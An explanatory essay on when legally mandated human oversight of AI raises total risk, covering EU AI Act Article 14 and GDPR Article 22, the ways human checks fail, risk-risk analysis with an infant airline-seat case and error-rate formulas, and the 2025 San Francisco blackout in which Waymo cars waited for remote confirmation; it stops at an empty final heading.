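# When mandatory human oversight of AI increases total risk

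## What human oversight rules require and how human checks fail

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews, approves or supervises what an automated system does. Some organisations adopt it voluntarily, but many do so because of an oversight mandate, which is a law, regulation or other binding policy that requires it. Such mandates are common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a survey in which Ben Green counted more than forty government policies requiring human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

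Rules require human oversight because automated systems make mistakes that can hurt people, and a person who checks the output can stop some of them before they do damage. But the person may also miss a mistake, spoil a correct output or respond too late, so a mandate can add more harm than it removes. Whether it does depends heavily on what the rule requires and what the person is there for.

### In the loop and on the loop

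A human is in the loop when nothing takes effect until a person approves it, as when a phone drafts a reply to a text message but doesn't send it until its owner presses "send." With adaptive cruise control, a human is on the loop, because the car holds its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead by itself while the driver watches and can brake at any moment.

The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. If the phone's owner falls asleep, the message stays unsent, whereas a car whose driver falls asleep keeps going. Either a missing action or an unchecked one can be more dangerous, depending on the setting. Designers have to decide in advance what the system does when no human answers in time. This behaviour is called the safe default, but how safe it is depends on how well the designer predicted the situation.

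Writers use "in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including people with no real ability to change the outcome and many whom other writers would place "on" the loop. They also point out that whether a person is in the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. Nobody operates a modern lift if the task is only moving the cabin between floors, but if it includes deciding when to call the lift and where to go, the passenger makes most of the decisions.

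### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. It must also build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

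According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output;
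- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing in this list requires anyone to approve outputs one at a time. For many systems, a deployer could probably comply by having a human on the loop with good training, a clear display and a working stop button. So calling the Act a general human-in-the-loop law is a little misleading.

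Article 14(5) is much stricter. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The paragraph does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's verdict, and seeing it can sway their judgment. There is also a large exception: the two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

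The duty on automation bias is weak by comparison. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, but Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may approve wrong outputs. It is also unclear how an inspector would check compliance. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), setting clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective, or whether an overseer has recognised automation bias, is an unsolved problem. Article 26 helps by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, but it doesn't provide a measure of performance either.

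None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July, postponed it. The National Law Review reported a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

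### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The usual example is a lender whose website refuses a loan application without an employee looking at it.

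*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Safeguards apply to decisions made under these exceptions. Where the basis is consent or a contract, they include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

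This creates a third arrangement, in which the machine decides immediately and a person reviews the decision if someone complains. People who are content with the result face no delay, but the review doesn't help those who never learn that they can complain or who lack the energy to.

Most of the legal argument about Article 22 concerns the word "solely". If any human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, an organisation can avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". This nominal review, recorded as done but almost never changing a decision, would comply with the wording of the law while protecting nobody. Crootof and colleagues note that Kaminski, in earlier work, read the article as requiring meaningful involvement, which would prevent this. They also relay an objection from the researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that is harder to answer. The article applies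 to the final decision with significant effects, so it can miss earlier automated steps, such as a hidden score that largely determines a caseworker's conclusion.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, it held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. How strongly a lender draws on a score is a question of fact that is difficult to answer.

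The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of a wider package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had only just settled their position for negotiations on the package in late October 2026. The existing text applies until a new law is adopted.

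### What the overseer is for

Both rules assume that a person adds something, but Crootof and colleagues complain, with some justification, that policymakers rarely say what. They describe nine roles a person in the loop might play, only one of which is improving accuracy.

Most people have this corrective role in mind. It covers factual errors and outputs that are right on average but wrong for the case at hand. For example, software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume a blood transfusion is available, and a doctor who knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct for that. A person may also correct for bias, such as when face recognition performs worse on Black women than on white men.

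Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without human review. Its MIDAS system flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. When they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers contributed, and 44% is still a terrible error rate. But the gap suggests that human review had some value. The state later agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

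Other roles have less to do with accuracy:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
| --- | --- |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it breaks |
| Justification | Give reasons that the affected person can understand and answer |
| Dignity | Make sure that a human being, and not only a machine, considers someone's case |
| Accountability | Be legally or morally answerable for the outcome |
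| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the system down, or slow its adoption |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

Several of the reasons for requiring human oversight involve the chance to contest a decision. Someone who is denied parole or fired needs to know the reasons in order to decide whether to fight the decision, and then needs somebody with the power to change it. On one view of dignity, human presence matters only because it gives people a voice. The stronger view is that having a machine judge a person's life is objectifying in itself, even if the verdict is accurate and the appeals process is good.

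Which of these a regulator has in mind matters in practice. Error rates can show whether a person in the corrective role is worth having, but they cannot refute the strong view of dignity, whose holders may accept a few more errors to keep a human decision. That position is coherent if its holders admit that the extra errors do harm and say who is harmed. It makes little sense to defend a mandate as a safety measure and then switch to dignity once the evidence shows that it makes people less safe, without having asked whether the arrangement offers any dignity. If a clerk approves a file every few seconds, the person it concerns is neither protected nor treated with respect.

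The roles can also conflict. Friction, though useful when the danger is a runaway trading algorithm, is harmful when an overseer in the resilience role has only seconds to act.

### How a human check can fail

Adding a person to an automated system creates a new system with its own faults, which can be slower than the machine alone and show no better judgment than the person alone. People handle context and surprises well, and machines are fast and consistent, but it doesn't follow that the pair will outperform either one. Crootof and colleagues call this mistaken assumption the MABA-MABA trap, after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

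The best known of these faults is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes two forms of it, overlooking problems that the system failed to flag and acting on its bad advice. The standard account goes back to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which traced the problem largely to how people allocate attention. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

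If they are right, the awareness that Article 14(4)(b) requires will not help much by itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is somewhat more hopeful. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) cites research in which exposing operators to actual system failures during training reduced the bias. Training may reduce the bias without preventing it, and Bengio and colleagues add that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Regulators could act on these factors, though a warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough.

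Human checks also fail when overseers who would recognise an error have stopped looking carefully. Attention drifts when almost nothing goes wrong, so people monitor a more reliable system less attentively. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for much more than half an hour if little happens on it.

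Bainbridge's deeper argument, which the EDPS quotes at length, is that even when fully alert, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job properly. The operator cannot follow the machine's steps in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

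This argument is serious, but it is strongest when the person and the machine do the same task with the same information. The doctor who knows the patient's religion does not need to estimate risk better than the software, because the doctor has a fact that the software lacks.

Bainbridge also described how people who let a machine do their work get worse at doing it themselves. The decline goes unnoticed until the machine fails and they have to take over, usually at the worst moment and in the hardest cases. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of this among users of current AI tools but caution that the research is young. A mandate that relies on experienced people as the backstop may therefore work well for some years, then become less effective as they retire and are replaced by people who never learned to do the job unaided.

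Delay causes harm that builds up while everyone waits for the reviewer. Requests may queue because there are too few reviewers, or the task may be too fast for any human. Nobody can make a considered decision in the milliseconds before a crash, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of chat applications with millions of users, where no workforce could read every answer before it is sent. Harm from delay is easy to overlook because the reviewer who causes it may make no error.

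Conflicting authority arises when two people, or a person and a machine, can both give orders and the people involved do not know whose order counts. In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. As Crootof and colleagues recount it, the captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer steering control without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship changed direction unexpectedly, and the crew thought they could no longer steer it.

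A less obvious form of the conflict arises when the law gives the overseer power to override the system, but managers discourage its use or set targets that leave no time for it. The EDPS also warns that operators hold back because they fear personal consequences if they overrule the system and it later proves to have been right.

When such a check fails, the overseer tends to get the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. The researcher M. C. Elish named this position the moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the people who designed or bought it. This is unfair to the operator, and it is also dangerous, because an organisation that has blamed the operator has less reason to look for the fault in the design. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy charged the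 captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers, and decided to replace the touchscreen controls with a physical wheel and throttles only after complaints in fleet surveys.

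## Counting both the risks a rule removes and the risks it adds

A mandate that causes some of these failures can still be worth having if human review prevents more harm than it causes. Regulators of food additives, cars and drinking water faced the same problem long before AI, and scholars developed risk-risk analysis to deal with it. Before deciding whether to adopt a rule, analysts count both the harm it would prevent and the harm it would create, in the same units where possible.

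In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) gathered case studies of American health and environmental policies that had created new risks. In their terms, the target risk is the harm a policy is supposed to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any harm that results from the attempt. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) compares countervailing risks to the side effects of medicine. A sensible doctor looks for the treatment whose benefits exceed its harms by the most, rather than refusing every drug that has side effects or ignoring the side effects. Wiener wants regulators to do the same, and to keep the effort spent on analysis in proportion to the mistakes it avoids.

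### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by who bears them and by whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk. This gives four types, which Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, a critique from 2002, set out along with these examples:

| Type | Who bears the new risk | Kind of harm | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
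| Risk offset | The same people | The same | After a ban on cyclamates, sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which came under the same suspicion |
| Risk substitution | The same people | Different | Putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of certain cancers but lets more microbes survive |
| Risk transfer | Other people | The same | Recycling lead batteries can move lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours |
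| Risk transformation | Other people | Different | Stricter fuel economy standards reduce pollution but can put more people in smaller, less safe cars |

Human review of AI can produce all four kinds of added risk. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis exposes the patient to the same danger the review was meant to prevent, which is an offset. If the review upholds the diagnosis but delays it until it is too late for treatment, that is a substitution. When moderators look at disturbing images so that other users don't have to, the review transfers the risk to them. When officials check benefit claims by hand to protect public money, claimants who go without income while they wait bear a transformed risk.

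The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Rascoff and Revesz point out that the people who breathe car exhaust and the people who ride in cars are largely the same. The typology is mainly useful for showing where to look for harms, because an agency can easily overlook one that is another agency's responsibility or that falls on people who have no say in the decision.

Some options lower both risks. Wiener's example is the airbag. According to 1997 figures from the US road safety agency, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could kill fewer children and save more adults, and Wiener calls such an option "risk-superior". Finding one usually takes an invention or a redesign, so a regulator who only chooses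 between adopting a rule and dropping it may never find it.

### Child seats in aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, has wanted for decades to require a separate, secured seat. Everyone in the dispute agrees that an infant is safer in a separate seat. But families would generally have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

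Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated how many families would have to drive instead of fly before a rule requiring child seats on planes caused more deaths than it prevented. Children under two boarded US flights about 6.5 million times a year. At the average death rate of 27.7 per 100 million boardings, about 1.8 of them would be expected to die each year. A child seat is unlikely to help in a crash that nobody survives, and only 30% of deaths occurred in crashes with survivors, which leaves about 0.54 deaths a year that child seats might prevent.

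The three doctors next estimated how much a seat protects a child. They had little data from aircraft, so they drew on car crashes and an earlier government analysis. They assumed that in a survivable crash, a child in a seat has half the average passenger's risk of dying, and a child on a lap has 2.5 times the risk of a child in a seat. That gives 0.27 deaths a year with seats and about 0.68 without them, so the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.05 to 1.6 deaths prevented a year.

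To estimate the deaths the rule would add, Newman and colleagues assumed that a family which gave up flying would drive an extra 300 miles for each flight it did not board. They set the parents' risk of death per mile at 30% of the average driver's, since the parents would probably be sober, about 30 years old and often on rural motorways. Even with this lower risk, the rule would cause a net increase in deaths if more than 5.4% of families switched to driving. That threshold rises to about 13% if the average flight is only 200 miles, and drops to about 1% if the parents drive no more safely than anyone else. Their final estimate of the threshold was roughly 5 to 10%.

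They did not estimate how many families would actually switch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules, had estimated about 20% in 1995, but the NTSB rejected that figure as too high. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) lowered the estimate to about 14%. It calculated that the average family would pay 45% more for a trip, and assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips of under 500 miles, falling to 5% on trips of 1,000 miles or more. The switch to driving would cause 72 additional deaths over ten years, while the seats would save perhaps one infant, so the agency declined to require them.

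The 14% is the weakest number in the analysis. The FAA concedes that economists have not established how readily families switch between flying and driving, and it supports its figure for short trips by noting that 95% of travellers already drive such distances. But a family that flies 400 miles when nearly everyone else drives probably has a reason to, and may be less likely to switch than the average traveller. The FAA replies that its conclusion would hold even if it had overstated the deaths fivefold, because there would still be about 14 deaths for each infant saved.

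A fivefold cut would bring the share of families switching to about 3%, below the threshold that Newman and colleagues found. The two analyses can disagree because flying had become much safer. The FAA found only three infants in 32 years whom a seat would have saved, all between 1987 and 1994. When planes crash less often, seats prevent fewer deaths, so fewer extra car journeys are enough to cancel the benefit.

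The dispute continues. In 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet at more than 16,000 feet while three infants were on laps. They escaped serious physical injury, but the NTSB repeated its request after the investigation. The FAA told CNN (2025) that it was still concerned about families driving instead. Safe Ride News' *Safer Airplane Travel With Babies and Young Children* (2026) still advises parents who have not bought a seat for their baby to ask the airline for an empty one.

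The critics are right that Newman and colleagues did not count injuries from turbulence. An NTSB investigator described an infant who landed a few rows behind its mother. But including injuries would probably not justify the rule, because car crashes cause so many more of them. The FAA estimated about 1,400 additional serious injuries on the road over ten years.

There may also be a risk-superior option. An airline could let parents reserve the adjacent seat for free if they agree to give it up when the flight fills. Many infants would then travel in a child seat, and no family would have a reason to drive instead. According to Newman and colleagues, the FAA modeled this option in 1995 and found it far better than a mandate.

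### The sum for human review

Suppose that an AI system gets a share e of its cases wrong. A human reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, which is the catch rate, but also changes a share o of the correct outputs for the worse, which is the wrongful override rate. The errors that the reviewer misses amount to e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors that the reviewer introduces amount to (1 − e)o. The error rate after review is therefore:

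**e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o**

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 cases, catches half of the errors, and introduces errors into 1% of the correct outputs. These rates are illustrative, but neither sounds bad for a reviewer.

| AI errors before review | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |

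If the AI makes 1,000 errors, human review reduces the total by 410. If it makes 200, review barely reduces the total, and if it makes 100, review increases the total by about half. The reviewer is equally skilled in each case, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil.

Review reduces the number of errors when the reviewer catches more than they introduce, that is, when ec is greater than (1 − e)o. Collecting the terms in e gives the break-even condition:

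**e > o / (c + o)**

For this reviewer the threshold is 0.01/0.51, or just under 2%. It depends on the ratio of o to c, so halving the wrongful override rate lowers it to about 1%, the same as doubling the catch rate to 100%. Teaching reviewers when to leave an output alone may therefore be more productive than urging them to be more vigilant.

An organisation can only use the condition if it knows both rates, and it cannot get either from a log of overrides. A reviewer who changes 3% of outputs might be fixing hundreds of errors or creating them. To find out, someone has to independently establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including cases the reviewer approved.

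Errors in the output are also only part of the harm. The full comparison needs terms for delay, for displacement and for designers who take less care because a reviewer exists:

**(1 − s)[e′(1 − c) + (1 − e′)o + d] + sr < e**

Here d is the average harm from waiting for review, in errors per case, s is the share of cases that the mandate shifts to an alternative, and r is the alternative's error rate. The AI's error rate may also change once its developer knows that a person will check the output, and e′ is the new rate. If the left side is smaller than e, the mandate does more good than harm.

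Delay can reverse the result. In the 1,000-error example, if in one case out of twenty waiting does as much harm as an error, the delay adds the equivalent of 500 errors, more than the 410 that the reviewer prevented. If the review takes a few minutes and nobody is in a hurry, d is close to zero.

As with child seats, a rule can push people towards a riskier alternative. Suppose review cuts an AI's errors from 300 to 247 in 10,000 cases, but makes the service so slow or expensive that some customers return to an older method with an error rate of 20%. The benefit is gone once about 3% of customers have left. For the AI that makes 1,000 errors, about 29% would have to leave, because review prevents many more errors.

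Designers can also cancel the benefit of review without becoming very careless. If the developer of the 300-error system relies on the reviewer and releases it with 410 errors instead, the reviewed system is slightly worse than the original was without review. The economist W. Kip Viscusi described a similar "lulling effect" in consumers, arguing that child-resistant caps led parents to take less care about where they kept medicines. Rascoff and Revesz doubt that the literature on lulling effects is sound, and how parents store medicines is in any case weak evidence of how software companies behave. A regulator should measure how review changes developers' behavior. Review could even lead them to release systems with fewer errors, because a reviewer who records corrections gives the developer a list of faults to fix.

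### Why the catch rate may fall as errors become rare

In the table, the reviewer catches half of the errors, however many there are. That share is probably too high for very reliable systems. Reviewers' attention drifts when almost nothing goes wrong, so c may fall as e falls.

The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Developers tend to fix the obvious faults first, and those are the ones a human reviewer would have caught. The rest may look plausible to someone with the same information as the machine.

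If the catch rate drops from 50% to 20% and the wrongful override rate stays at 1%, the threshold rises from 2% to 4.8%. For the AI that makes 300 errors, review would then raise the total to 337, whereas the more attentive reviewer lowered it.

However, a reviewer who has stopped looking will probably also make fewer wrongful overrides. If c and o both fall to a tenth of their former values, the threshold stays the same but the benefit shrinks. With 1,000 AI errors, the reviewer would prevent a net 41 instead of 410. Nominal review leaves the error rate at about e, but it can cause as much delay as proper review.

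An AI system's error rate can change with each new version, so a count of the risks an oversight mandate removes and adds can go out of date within a few years of the mandate's adoption. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, favours adjusting regulation over time as regulators learn more, which suits such systems. A mandate with no review date continues to rely on the error rate of the system its drafters had in mind.

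### Side benefits and the charge of pretext

Rascoff and Revesz accept that rules can have harmful side effects, but they object that risk-risk analysis covers only those and leaves out the beneficial ones. Limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, reduced air pollution as intended, but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analysis that counts unintended harms but not unintended benefits will be biased against regulation.

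Graham and Wiener had considered side benefits and expected them to be less common than side risks. They argued that well-organised groups press regulators to remove a risk, and regulators have little reason to notice when it shifts to people who are absent from the discussion. They saw no similar pressure that would produce accidental benefits, and officials who foresee such a benefit may try to reduce it or to win political support from the people who would receive it.

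Rascoff and Revesz have the stronger case. The opposing argument covers only risks that move to other people, which are two of Graham and Wiener's four types. Regulators also usually hear from rival groups, and a lobby has good reason to favour a proposal with side benefits because the beneficiaries may become its allies. Trimming those benefits from a proposal is often impossible. For example, an official could hardly tighten the limit on sulphur dioxide while preventing the accompanying fall in greenhouse gases.

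An estimate of how human review affects total risk should include its benefits, such as faults that the developer fixes because a reviewer reported them and skills that staff keep because they still practise them. The same standard of evidence should apply to harms and benefits. If an analyst includes a speculative loss from careless designers, it would be odd to exclude a speculative gain from better fault reports.

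Another objection concerns motive. Rascoff and Revesz trace the method's rise to two periods of hostility to regulation in Washington, one beginning with Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the other with the Republican victory in Congress in 1994. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty reports that risk had become "a four-letter word" among many environmentalists, who believed that risk analysis held back protection.

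They had some grounds for suspicion. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a proposal to limit more than six hundred air contaminants in workplaces, arguing that the cost could put people out of work and that poorer workers would be less healthy. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics", and the office backed down. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had used the argument to get around a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits, and had applied it incorrectly.

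Wiener would exclude the health effects of spending money from the analysis. A countervailing risk, like a drug's side effect, would exist even if the intervention were free, whereas the health effects of spending come from how limited resources are allocated. On this view, the wages of human reviewers belong in the budget and should not be counted again as lost lives, but delay and wrongful overrides should be counted as risks.

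Wiener also denies that concern about side effects has a "political brand". Conservatives may worry about the side effects of environmental rules, but liberals can use the same reasoning against dams, harsh prison sentences and police chases. In California in 1994, 1,983 of 8,074 police chases ended in collisions, which killed 39 people, including 12 bystanders, according to a newspaper report that Wiener cites. He also thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm.

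A rule can still be justified after counting the risks it adds. In 1999 a US appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider whether ground-level ozone, a pollutant that harms the lungs, also protects people by blocking ultraviolet light. The agency concluded in 2001 that the lost protection was negligible compared with the benefits of its stricter ozone standard.

Still, a correct method can be misused if only one side has the money and data to apply it. A company that sells an automated system knows how long each review takes and has an incentive to publicise it, but may never publish its records of the errors that reviewers caught. A regulator that accepts the review times without demanding the error records will underestimate what human review achieves.

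### Rare, correlated and irreversible failures

The basic formula counts every error equally, though a wrongful arrest does more harm than a misrouted email. Weighting each error by the harm it does is a fairly easy fix. If the errors a reviewer catches are ten times as harmful as the ones the reviewer introduces, the threshold in the example falls from about 2% to 0.2%, and review is worthwhile even for the AI that makes only 100 errors. Irreversible harm, such as a death, may need an even larger weight.

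Rare failures are harder to handle because they may not appear in the data. They can also be correlated, since every copy of a system may share the same fault. Suppose the AI with 100 errors handles 10,000 cases a year, and once in twenty years a faulty update makes it get 4,000 wrong. A one-year trial would probably miss the bad year and find that the reviewer adds 49 errors. Over the nineteen ordinary years, the reviewer would add 931 errors. But in the bad year, a reviewer who recognised the pattern early and stopped the system could prevent most of the 4,000 errors, which is more than the reviewer added in all the other years.

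This is a good argument for giving a person the power to stop the system, but a weaker one for having a person approve every case. Someone on the loop, watching for sudden changes in the pattern of outputs, might stop the faulty update without adding the 931 errors. Human reviewers can also fail together if they have had the same training or rely on the same misleading display.

No formula can supply the probability of a failure that nobody has seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the climate and the world economy have so many interacting parts that important aspects of them are unpredictable, though people can still make reasonably reliable statements about much of what such systems do. An analyst can test whether the conclusion holds under pessimistic assumptions, as Newman and colleagues did when they varied their estimate from 0.05 to 1.6 deaths a year. If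 the case against a mandate no longer holds once a plausible catastrophe is included, the average is not a good reason to drop the mandate.

### Rights that do not reduce to error counts

Some people would reject this calculation even if every number in it were right. A safety expert asked CNN why the law requires an infant to be buckled in a car but allows a parent to hold one on a plane. This could be a claim about fairness, that an infant is owed the same protection as every other passenger even if other families would drive instead. One could also hold that the FAA is responsible for deaths in the aircraft it regulates, but not for deaths that follow from a parent's decision to drive.

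The argument from parental choice is weak here because the infant in the car did not choose to drive. It is stronger when the people who bear the countervailing risk understand and accept it themselves. An adult who declines a quick automated decision has chosen to wait for a human one, unlike someone whom a mandate forces to wait.

Human review raises the same difficulty when its purpose is dignity rather than accuracy. If people have a right to be heard by a human, a regulator can treat that right as a fixed requirement and choose the safest arrangement that satisfies it. Depending on what the right covers, that might be a human hearing before every decision or a prompt one for anyone who asks. Counting the errors under each arrangement can help the regulator compare them, but it doesn't settle whether the right exists.

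Rights can also weigh against more review. A defendant loses something important when a judge detains them despite a correct prediction that release would be safe, and so does a patient who is treated too late because someone had yet to sign a file.

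## Driverless cars waiting for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross a junction without working lights, but they sometimes stopped first to get confirmation from a remote worker. That evening the requests arrived faster than workers could answer them, so cars stood in the road waiting for a reply.

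### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

At a dark signal, a Waymo car follows the rule for a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases the software also sends a request to remote staff, who look at the scene and confirm that it is safe to go but do not steer the car. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that the car waits until a person answers.

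Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon and reported that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm, and that they had to spend time moving it to make room for other units. It also reports that emergency dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline for first responders from roughly 3 pm.

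At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that the city had sent out at 5:14. Staff called the hotline at 5:28, then again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, at 5:32, firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city twice messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one fire unit. A dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was on hold ten minutes later.

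Waymo had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm it suspended its taxi service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. This did not clear the streets immediately, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. One reason may be that Waymo let trips in progress continue. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company's incident response manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

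Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo reported in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

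### Why the queue grew

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each minute or how many its staff could answer, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and receive 25. The queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait 7.5 minutes while the staff answer the requests ahead of it.

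The staff in this example can handle only 80% of the requests during the surge, so the backlog and the delay keep growing until it ends. If requests drop to 10 a minute after the first half hour, the staff need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

A waiting car sends no new requests about other junctions, which slows the queue's growth, but it may hold up cars behind it that then need help themselves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed from pictures of the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking others. He suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Answering requests in order of arrival is a bad rule if the tenth car in the queue is blocking the first nine or an ambulance.

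Emergency workers who knew which cars were doing the most harm had trouble telling Waymo. At the March hearing, the company said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the first responder hotline, so a dispatcher trying to free an ambulance had to wait too.

A company could easily believe it had enough staff until the day of such a surge. Suppose the same team, which can handle 20 requests a minute, receives an average of 10 a minute on an ordinary day. If the requests are independent, as when one car meets a double-parked van while another meets roadworks across town, they will exceed 20 in only about one minute out of 600. The next minute will probably be quieter, and the short queue will clear.

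In a blackout, requests from different cars are no longer independent, because every car in the area meets dark traffic signals at the same time. The number of requests also stays high for hours. In the example, demand at two and a half times the usual level is enough to overwhelm a team with twice the usual capacity.

A larger fleet can make this worse. Random fluctuations in demand partly cancel out across more cars, so the company needs proportionally less spare capacity on ordinary days. With ten times as many cars and an average of 100 requests a minute, a team that can answer 130 will fall behind about as rarely as the smaller team did. But if a blackout multiplies demand by two and a half, the team receives 250 requests a minute. After half an hour, 3,600 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait almost 28 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes for the smaller fleet. Something similar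 may have happened at Waymo. The company wrote that it set up the checks during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale.

Delay therefore depends heavily on how many other cases need attention at the same moment, unlike a reviewer's catch rate or wrongful override rate. A trial on ordinary days would put the average harm from waiting close to zero, a figure useless for predicting the harm in a blackout.

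### What the check was worth

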